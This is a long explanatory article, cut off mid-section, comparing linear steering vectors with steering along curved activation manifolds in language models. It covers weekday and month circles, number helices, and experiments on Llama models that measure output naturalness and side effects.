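# Steering language models along curved manifolds compared with linear steering vectors

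## Steering vectors and curved representations

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs, while leaving its weights and the user's prompt unchanged. For example, to make a chatbot flatter its users less, someone can find a pattern of internal activity that goes with flattery and weaken it as the chatbot writes its answer. The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, which moves the model's internal state in a straight line. Since 2025, several groups have instead moved the state along a curve fitted to the states the model produces without steering. They argue that models arrange some concepts along curves, so a straight push moves the model through states it would not otherwise enter. Experiments must test whether following the curve gives better control and what else it changes.

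### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in 1,600-dimensional space.

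Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes something from the activation and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. In symbols, the stream after layer l is

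h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here a_l is the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_l is the output of a small network that processes each position separately.

Each layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the stream's vector h by a matrix W. Ignoring a rescaling step at the start of each layer, adding a vector v to the stream changes the result to W(h + v) = Wh + Wv, which is the old result plus a fixed offset. The offset may have complicated effects on the rest of the layer's computation. Adding a vector is still the obvious way to intervene, because every layer already changes the stream by adding a vector to it.

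### The linear recipe

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors from a single pair of prompts. To make text more loving, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations entering a chosen layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Subramani and colleagues had earlier found each steering vector by a separate numerical optimisation, which the subtraction method avoids.

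A vector from one pair also carries whatever else happens to distinguish those two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to cancel such accidents. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question and differs only in the final answer letter, A or B, so that one version shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. The recipe has three steps:

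1. Run the model on n pairs and record the activation at the answer letter, at one layer.
2. Compute v = (mean activation over the positive prompts) − (mean activation over the negative prompts).
3. While the model writes its answer, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way.

A centroid is the average of all activations that share a label, so v is the vector from one centroid to the other. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model and found the largest effects around layer 13.

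In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of answers showing "corrigibility", a willingness to accept changes by the developers, was 0.45 at α = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at α = +1. For sycophancy, the same three settings gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on this test. Larger multipliers reduced the quality of free-form text, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, so the team limited α. Later methods face the same trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

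### Why a straight line should work

The recipe depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The idea goes back at least to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and count 447 new papers using it in 2025.

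Suppose that an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Adding αw₁ then raises x₁ by α and leaves every other x unchanged. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, changing the first concept has little effect on a layer that reads the second. In this picture, α controls the strength of one concept, and side effects come only from overlap between directions.

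Researchers disagree about how much of the hypothesis is true. In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which models represent all their concepts this way, from a weak version, in which they represent only some of them this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is hard to refute because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule it out for others. They also point out that the best-known mathematical results supporting the hypothesis apply only to the last layer, just before the model converts activations into token probabilities. Steering usually acts on the middle layers instead.

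In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and a pair of vectors whose sum steers towards a third task unrelated to either of theirs. Both results contradict the assumption that steering effects scale and add linearly. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce these effects, and a difference of centroids may behave better. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to consider centroid differences more natural.

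### The weekday circle and the number helix

Another kind of exception, concepts that need more than one direction, prompted the work on curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then examined the activations using only one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and another represented the months.

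Curved representations plausibly originate in the statistics of text. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, notes in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. A model that represents words by which other words they appear with would therefore arrange the days of the week in a loop.

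Engels and colleagues intervened on the plotted circle to test whether it plays a part in the model's computation. They used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They learned a linear map from the activation at the weekday token to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day, which suggests that the models use the circle for day arithmetic.

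Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, and concentrated on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape made by a line and four circles a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, and the circle with period 2 represents whether the number is odd or even.

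To test the helix, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation of the first number with the helix's version of a different number, and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the real activation, 6.13 for using the same number of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. The principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the helix probably captures only part of how the model stores numbers.

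### Curved does not mean unreadable

Linear tools can still identify weekdays. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 and each is scored by how far it lies in the direction of Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62 and the others score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from the other days, and the same method works for every day. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to find the circle, and they call the weekdays "linear" in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions, though more than one.

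Chris Olah drew the same distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He separates the claim that concepts are one-dimensional from the claim that they add together and that a stronger concept has a longer vector, and he considers the second claim more important. A circle of days can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first, because each day has its own ray from the centre and length along the ray gives intensity.

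Linear probes fail on some arrangements of points. If one class forms a small ring and another forms a larger ring around it, no straight line separates them. Lee and colleagues list such a case, which Csordás and colleagues found in a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. But a probe's failure is weak evidence by itself that information is represented nonlinearly, because the same information may be linear under different labels. Nanda and colleagues found an example in a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When they trained linear probes to classify each disc as black or white, accuracy was 62–75%. It rose to 99% when the probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

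The circle does rule out using a single steering vector for "later in the week". The vector from Monday to Tuesday and the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday point 51° apart, so repeatedly adding the first one leads off the circle and never reaches Wednesday. Linear operations are enough to read the day, but each move to the next day requires a vector in a different direction.

### Manifolds, coordinates and geodesics

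A manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional curve or surface inside a higher-dimensional space. For example, a road over hills is a one-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Its intrinsic coordinate is the distance along the road, a single number that specifies a position on it. For days of the week, the coordinate would run from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday.

Researchers have no direct view of such a curve and must fit one. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, average the activations for each day to get seven centroids, then draw a cubic spline through them, a standard way of joining points smoothly. The result is an activation manifold. If s(u) is the point on it with intrinsic coordinate u, two routes lead from centroid h₀ to centroid h₁ as t goes from 0 to 1:

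- straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁
- along the manifold: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

Rearranging the first gives h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), which is the steering recipe with the difference of centroids as v and t as α. The second averages the coordinates instead of the activations, so every intermediate point stays on the fitted curve.

The straight and curved routes are both geodesics, the shortest paths between two points under a chosen measure of distance. The shortest path is a straight line if every direction and region of activation space counts equally, and the shorter way around the curve if the path must stay on the manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore describe steering as a choice of geometry, in which choosing the straight line means ignoring where natural activations lie.

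*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that models curve their representations of concepts because this lets later layers compute more. If the years of a century lay on a straight line, a linear read-out could recover little beyond the year or a multiple of it. If the line curves through extra dimensions that carry the square and higher powers of the year, a linear read-out can also recover how close a year is to 1950, for example. The paper also proves that if the similarity of nearby activations depends only on how close the underlying values are, then lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept itself. Distance along the curve, unlike straight-line distance, would then reflect distance in the concept. In GPT-2-small, the order of the twentieth century's years along their curve matches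 the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Modell and colleagues found that the weekday curve in Mistral 7B looks like a circle when projected onto the best-chosen plane, but also weaves up and down in three dimensions.

### Chord and arc

An idealised week shows what might go wrong with a straight path. Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°, and steer from one to the other. The straight path is a chord, which cuts across the inside. The path along the manifold is an arc through Tuesday and Wednesday, 1.38 times as long. Halfway along, the two stand at these distances:

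| Distance to | Chord's midpoint | Arc's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the circle | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday and Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Friday and Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

Saturday is more than four times as far as Tuesday from the arc's midpoint, but only one and a half times as far from the chord's midpoint. If later layers identify the day by something like nearness, the arc's midpoint should produce a clear answer, divided between Tuesday and Wednesday, and the chord's midpoint a vague one.

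As an illustration, a hypothetical read-out could score each day by how far the activation extends in that day's direction, multiply the scores by five, and convert them to probabilities with softmax, the function language models use on their outputs. At the arc's midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each, while Friday, Saturday and Sunday, which are not on the route, get 0.05% between them. At the chord's midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday fall to 29% each, and the three off-route days rise to a combined 14%.

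The arc and the chord also differ in how long each day stays nearest. On the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday are each the nearest day for a third of the path. On the chord, Monday is nearest for the first 36%, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14% each, and Thursday for the rest. A model steered along the chord might seem to jump from Monday to Thursday, even though the chord passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order.

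Real models may not behave like this drawing. Engels and colleagues also moved the weekday point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. The chord passes through the same angles as the arc, so a model whose answers depended only on the angle would give the same answers, in the same order, on either path.

The other doubt is whether the arc between the seven centroids is real, since the spline supplies everything between them. Olah suggested that if it is, "midnight on Tuesday" should fall between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's activation towards the day before and the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same shifts, but none were larger than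 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days did not produce activations along the arcs either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues found that activations stayed near one of the two days' rays and moved inwards as the odds evened out, ending 21–27% closer to the centre. Both midpoints in the drawing lie between two rays, so neither matches these activations, and the chord's midpoint is also much closer to the centre. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters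 after the team subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They leave open whether the same holds for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

The case for steering along the curve is a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that a straight path gives vaguer or stranger outputs than the arc. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B by steering along both paths and comparing the results. The second is that the arc does better because its points represent intermediate values of the concept. Evidence for the first part would not establish the second, because the arc also keeps the activation at full distance from the centre, and in the made-up read-out above, that alone is enough to sharpen the answer.

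## Days, months, letters and ages: steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues used addition problems whose answers come in a fixed order, so they could check whether a path between two answers passes through the answers that belong in between. They gave four kinds of problem to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

| Task | Example | Possible answers | Prompts |
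|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | What day is four days after Monday? | 7, in a loop | 49 |
| Months | What month is two months after June? | 12, in a loop | 84 |
| Letters | Start at F and go up by two | C to Z, in a line | 48 |
| Ages | Alice is 40 and Bob is 3 years older. How old is Bob? | 10 to 100, in a line | 909 |

The team recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt after layer 28. They grouped the activations by correct answer, so the Friday centroid averages the activations for "four days after Monday" and six other questions whose answer is Friday. The resulting curve represents the day the model is about to name, whereas the circle that Engels and colleagues edited represented the day mentioned in the question.

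Some of these averages come from few prompts. Each age has nine or ten, each day and month has seven, and each letter has only two. The grouping also doesn't depend on whether the model gets the sum right. Engels and colleagues found that the previous version, Llama 3 8B, got many similar weekday questions wrong. If Llama 3.1 does about as well, the Friday average includes some prompts on which the model was about to name another day.

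### Fitting the two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues first reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64, keeping the directions along which that task's prompts differ most. They then averaged the activations for each answer to get its centroid and joined the centroids with a cubic spline. The spline passes through every centroid, using a separate cubic polynomial between each pair of neighboring centroids, with slope and curvature matching wherever two polynomials meet. It forms a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two free ends for letters and ages.

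Every point on the curve also needs a coordinate. For letters and ages, the team set it by hand to the answer's place in the sequence. For weekdays and months, they supplied only the grouping and the decision to close the curve, then calculated the coordinate from each centroid's angle in the plane of the two directions with the most variation. Gupta and colleagues checked the order of the days in their own fits by looking for the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids, which always followed the calendar. Seven points allow 360 different closed tours, so this order is very unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

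The team then built a matching curve for the model's outputs. For each prompt, they took the next-token probabilities, summed those for different spellings of the same answer, and put the rest into one "other" category. An output on the weekday task is then eight numbers that add up to 1. Averaging the outputs that share a correct answer gives seven output centroids.

Before fitting a spline to these, the team replaced each probability with its square root. The squares of the new numbers add up to 1, so every output lies on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance between two outputs p and q is the straight-line distance between their positions on the sphere, divided by √2:

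d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs that give no probability to any of the same answers. An output with all its probability on Monday is 0.54 from one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday, and 1 from one with all its probability on Tuesday. Because the distance is calculated from the square roots of probabilities, it is sensitive to small amounts of probability appearing on answers that previously had none. A rise from 0 to 1% changes the square root by 0.1, while a rise from 50% to 51% changes it by only 0.007.

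The team drew the spline on a flat plane touching the sphere and then wrapped it back onto the surface, because a spline through the sphere's interior would not correspond to valid probabilities. The resulting curve, called the behaviour manifold, is a rough loop for weekdays. Goodfire attributes the loop to how the model spreads the leftover probability. When the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

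### Do the two curves match?

If the activation manifold reflects how the model behaves, answers that are far apart along it should also be far apart along the behavior manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between many pairs of points along both manifolds and computed the correlation. They then repeated the calculation, replacing distances along the activation manifold with straight-line distances between activations.

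| Task | Distance along the activation manifold | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The values in the table are correlations with distance along the behaviour manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the two manifolds have nearly the same shape, apart from a difference in scale.

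The high correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence of shared geometry than they appear, because both curves join their centroids in the same order. If the 91 age centroids were unrelated points, all equally far apart, a curve drawn through them in order of age would still put age 20 about forty steps from age 60. A curve drawn in the same order through 91 unrelated outputs would do the same. Distances along the two curves would then agree almost perfectly, even though the straight-line distances would contain no information about age. A correlation of 0.999 against 0.36 could therefore arise without any shared geometry beyond the order that the team supplied.

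The match is not guaranteed, since unequal gaps between neighbours can weaken it, and the months reached only 0.89. The right-hand column gives better evidence of real structure. Straight-line distances between weekday activations do not depend on a fitted curve, yet they correlate at 0.89 with distances between outputs.

### Two paths, fifty points each

For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues marked 50 evenly spaced points on a path from one centroid to the other. At each point they ran 16 prompts, overwrote the last token's activation at layer 28, and recorded the resulting output. They used all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 randomly sampled pairs for each of the other tasks.

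Each point comes from the formulas in the previous section, which blend either the two centroids or their coordinates on the spline as t runs from 0 to 1. Linear steering replaces the prompt's whole activation with that point, while manifold steering replaces only the part that lies within the 64 directions.

Each point on a path is a separate run, so the model does not move gradually from one answer to another. The team reused the same 16 prompts, which have various correct answers, for every pair. A path from Monday to Thursday might therefore use a question whose answer is Saturday, in which case the intervention has already overwritten Saturday with Monday at t = 0.

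### Output energy

To score a path, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far its outputs were from the behaviour manifold. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, a close relative of the Hellinger distance:

d_BC(p, q) = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The sum in brackets is 1 when two outputs are identical and falls to 0 as their overlap disappears, so the distance ranges from 0 to infinity. For each of the 50 points on the path, they measured the distance to the nearest position anywhere on the behaviour manifold. The output energy, E_BC, is the total of these distances.

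These totals are hard to interpret directly, so it helps to convert them to a more familiar scale. Dividing by 50 gives the average distance per point. If an output matches a natural one except that a fraction ε of its probability has moved to answers that have zero probability in the natural output, its distance from the natural output is −½ log(1 − ε). Setting this equal to the average distance and solving for ε gives the values in the last two columns below.

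| Task | E_BC, manifold | E_BC, linear | Equivalent misplaced probability, manifold | Equivalent misplaced probability, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 9% | 24% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 19% | 42% |

Manifold steering scored lower on all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The size of the difference varied widely. On weekdays and months, the average output along the straight path was only a few percentage points from a natural one, though the middle of the path must be worse than this average because both ends are centroids. On ages, the outputs along the straight path were very unnatural, but those along the curved path were not very natural either.

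The result for ages is odd, because those paths hardly leave the known centroids. One plotted path runs from age 36 to age 91 in 49 steps, or little more than a year per step, so the spline has almost nothing to fill in and most points are close to an average of real activations. Part of the energy on this task probably comes from something other than the choice of path, such as putting an average activation into a prompt about different people's ages. Individual unsteered outputs also scatter around the behaviour manifold, and their average distance from it would be a better baseline than zero.

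Output energy compares each output with the nearest point anywhere on the manifold, so it doesn't measure whether the model is making progress. A path on which the model answered "Monday" 50 times would score almost perfectly, and so would one that switched cleanly from Monday to Thursday, skipping the days between.

It also treats the interpolated parts of the behaviour manifold as natural. In an idealised week, where each output centroid puts all its probability on one day, an even split between Monday and Tuesday would lie on or near the curve and score about zero, while an even split between Monday and Thursday would score 0.35. That is reasonable if the model's uncertainty is usually between neighbouring days. But the spline would pass through or near the Monday–Tuesday split even if the model never produced one.

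### Jumps and stray tokens

The outputs show the difference between the paths more clearly than the energy does. In Goodfire's demonstration accompanying the paper, steering from Monday to Friday along the manifold moves probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday, although the route through Sunday and Saturday is one day shorter. On the straight path, the answer jumps between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation", and some of the probability goes to tokens that are not days.

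We would expect something similar from the chord across the idealised week in the previous section. The jumps are evidence against the conclusion of Engels and colleagues that the model uses only the angle around the circle. Distance from the centre evidently matters too, at least at the answer position in layer 28.

Stray probability needs a baseline because even the unsteered model puts some probability on tokens other than weekdays. Gupta and colleagues asked the same kind of question and found that the seven weekday tokens received 74% of the next-token probability. Output energy accounts for this because the behaviour manifold includes the "other" category at its natural level. However, merging all other tokens into one category hides where the stray probability goes, so a shift from "the" to "Thurs" looks identical to a shift from "the" to gibberish.

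The team found the same contrast in a small network trained to predict video frames of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. On the straight path between two positions, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path the car moved smoothly up the hill. Distances along the activation and behaviour manifolds correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The frames are stronger evidence than this correlation. The team computed the "behaviour" in it from the distances between activations and points on the activation manifold, so the two curves were related by construction.

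### What the straight path stands for

Linear steering usually adds a vector to the prompt's own activation. For the straight path in these experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues instead replace the activation with a blend of two centroids (average activations), which removes everything specific to the prompt at that position. They also make one replacement and read one token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues kept adding the vector as the model wrote. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes the finding as "cleaner, more targeted behavior changes than conventional linear steering vectors", but the experiment supports only a narrower claim about interpolating between centroids.

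The curve needs a further rule before it can replace a steering vector. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that the spline defines a path only between points on it, and a prompt's activation generally isn't one of them. Gupta and colleagues handle this by adding a shift to the prompt's activation. If the prompt mentions Monday and the target is the point s(u), the shift is s(u) minus the Monday centroid. When the target is another day's centroid, this is exactly the ordinary steering vector from one centroid to the other.

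Both methods end at the same centroid and differ only in the path they take to it. Someone who wants the model to say "Thursday" would set t = 1 and reach the Thursday centroid under either method, so the experiment doesn't show which method does this better. It compares them only on the states in between. In these tasks, every intermediate answer has its own labelled centroid, so someone who wants "Wednesday" can steer straight to it as well. Manifold steering would be more useful if the curve could reach values for which nobody had collected examples. One could test this by fitting the curve without Wednesday, steering to the gap, and checking whether the model says "Wednesday".

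Manifold steering keeps the part of the prompt's activation outside the 64 directions, while linear steering overwrites it, so differences between the two methods could come partly from the overwriting rather than the curve. This is probably harmless for weekdays. The 49 weekday prompts can differ along at most 48 directions, so if the team fitted the 64 directions to those prompts alone, the part outside them is the same for every prompt and the two methods coincide at the endpoints. The same argument applies to the 48 letter prompts. For months and ages, the part outside the 64 directions varies from prompt to prompt, so the two paths have slightly different endpoints.

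Oozeer and colleagues later applied the 64-direction rule to both paths and found almost equal output energies on weekdays. But each path reached its target day in at most 29% of cases, so this result gives little information about which path is more natural.

### Would a cruder path do as well?

Wurgaft and colleagues compare the spline with a single straight line and with a path that they optimised to reproduce chosen outputs. A simpler alternative to the spline would go from Monday to Thursday in three straight segments, through the Tuesday and Wednesday centroids. On the idealised circle, the midpoint of each segment is 90% of the way from the centre to the circle, compared with 22% for the midpoint of the direct line from Monday to Thursday. Passing through the intermediate centroids in order might therefore provide most of the benefit, even without a smooth curve.

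Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, steered in this way in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, working at layer 19 of the same model with continuous quantities such as temperature and hue. They divided each quantity into five to ten bins, computed a centroid for each bin, and moved in straight lines from one centroid to the next. They also added the resulting shift to the prompt's own activation instead of overwriting it. They wanted to check that the manifolds affect the model's behaviour, so they did not compare this path with a spline. Running both on the weekday task would separate the benefit of using the labels from the benefit of fitting a curve.

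Another alternative that takes little computation is to push each point of the chord outwards from the centre to the full radius. On a perfect circle, this turns the chord into the arc, travelled at an uneven speed. The real weekday curve also weaves up and down, so the corrected chord would differ slightly from the spline. If they performed equally well, the straight path's trouble would come from losing distance from the centre, and the detailed shape of the curve would not matter.

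Activations inside the circle may also be more normal for the model than the term "off-manifold" suggests. In a further experiment with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Harder sums make the model's answers less certain. The groups formed a series of circles arranged roughly in a cylinder. Steering around each of the first three circles kept the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on each successive circle. As the previous section described, Gupta and colleagues found that uncertain wording pulls activations towards the centre.

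So an activation closer to the centre may resemble the state of a model that is unsure which day to name. Some of the vagueness on the straight path could then be ordinary uncertainty. Output energy would penalise that uncertainty because the behaviour manifold runs only through averages. Uncertainty about the day is a less convincing explanation when probability shifts to outputs other than weekdays.

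### Steering earlier in the model

Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept, but steering this late also makes a smooth result easier to get. The few remaining layers turn activations into token scores fairly directly, so a point halfway between two neighbouring centroids will tend to give an answer halfway between two days. A smooth result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the points in between.

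Gupta and colleagues tested this at layer 2 by steering around the weekday curve at constant speed and measuring how quickly the output changed. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, so a plot of the response looks like a staircase. At layer 28, the same movement produced a much smoother change.

They also measured how strongly a small push along the curve at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. In neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", the effect in Llama was 3.7 times as large at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2-XL. Llama's ratio was 3.6 on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, so the choice of prompt does not explain the staircase.

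In the arithmetic test, Gupta and colleagues intervened on the day named in the question at layer 2 and on the position where the answer appears at layer 28. They switched positions because the model moves the information from the first to the second as it computes. Writing a day into the answer position had no effect on the answer before layer 18, and writing one into the question's weekday had stopped working by layer 22.

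The staircase fits their view that the weekdays are seven separate states. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, reports that Engels and colleagues had also described weekday and month representations as "mostly discontinuous". Gupta and colleagues are careful about how much the staircase can prove, though. Earlier work found that models are less sensitive to small changes to naturally occurring activations, but nobody knows exactly why, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies such activations. The scores of the weekday tokens also account for part of the pattern, since the seven peaks shrank but did not disappear when the team removed those tokens from the output.

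None of this makes the straight path at layer 28 look better, since it passed through the same final layers as the curve and still produced jumps and stray tokens. But it does weaken the idea that manifold steering works like a dial. At layer 2, moving steadily along the curve from Monday to Tuesday would leave the answer almost unchanged for a while, then change it quickly. Steering at a late layer may produce a mixture of two days, but that mixture could come from the last few layers rather than from anything the model represents as lying between them.

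### From weekdays to the traits people want to steer

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the brittleness, incoherence and off-target effects of linear steering come from assuming a flat geometry when the real one is curved. Their one-dimensional tasks do not test this for the behaviours people usually want to control. The authors acknowledge that they chose simple settings in which the outputs are the concepts themselves. For example, the model answers with the name of a day, so the order of the days appears directly in its next-token probabilities. They list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as cases still to test, and note that it may not be possible to infer the geometry of such traits from behaviour in the same way.

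The fitting procedure would also be harder to apply. It needs a set of labels and either a known order for them or a shape that reveals the order. Days and ages meet both requirements, but there is no agreed list of degrees of sycophancy, and sycophancy may not vary along a single line. The authors say that a method for finding and navigating manifolds without such knowledge would make the approach much more widely applicable. They steer the answer directly, but they expect the most interesting uses to involve changing a quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer.

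Flattery can extend over many sentences, and no single token shows how flattering a reply is. The authors would expect steering along a sycophancy manifold, if one exists, to change the character of a whole response. Their output energy measure covers only the next token. It includes probability that moves from the weekdays to the "other" category, but it would miss a side effect that appears ten words into an answer.

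## Grids and number distributions: changing one property and not another

Output energy adds up every departure from the model's natural outputs, so it can't show which property of an output has changed. A concept with two coordinates allows a more specific test. For example, a set of numbers has an average and a spread, and either can change without the other. If steering the average also changes the spread, researchers can measure that side effect exactly.

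### Forecasting random numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) built such a test from lists of random numbers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, prompts such as "533,460,689,432," in which every number came from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures spread, specify the curve. About two-thirds of the numbers fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

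Llama 3.2 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities after a comma form a complete forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matches the distribution that produced them. The prompt doesn't include the mean or the spread, so the model has to infer both from the examples.

The team recorded activations at the commas. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the centroids for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 form a curve. With the mean fixed at 500, the centroids for standard deviations from 20 to 200 form a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families.

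### Halfway from 300 to 700

The task was to take activations from prompts with a mean of 300 and raise the forecast's mean towards 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. For the linear method, Sarfati and colleagues subtracted one centroid from the other and added half of the difference to each activation at the last layer:

s = (centroid for mean 700) − (centroid for mean 300)

h′ = h + 0.5s

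This is the ordinary steering method with α = 0.5. It adds to the prompt's own activation, whereas the straight path in the weekday experiments replaces it. If the activations for different means were evenly spaced along a straight line, adding half of the vector would produce a mean of 500 and leave the spread unchanged.

In the experiment, the forecasts were much wider by the time their mean reached 500. Sarfati and colleagues describe them as having "a large variance" but show its size only in plots. Steering along a spline through the centroids instead raised the mean while the standard deviation stayed close to 100. An independent reproduction, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), found the same contrast.

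Three simple forecasts give a sense of how large the widening could be:

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 500 | 100 |
| An even mixture of the forecasts for 300 and 700 | 500 | 224 |
| Every number from 0 to 999 equally likely | 500 | 289 |

However, the standard deviation doesn't describe the whole shape of a forecast. A forecast with one wide hump can have the same standard deviation as one with separate humps at 300 and 700, but 500 is unlikely only in the second.

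### Why the spread widens

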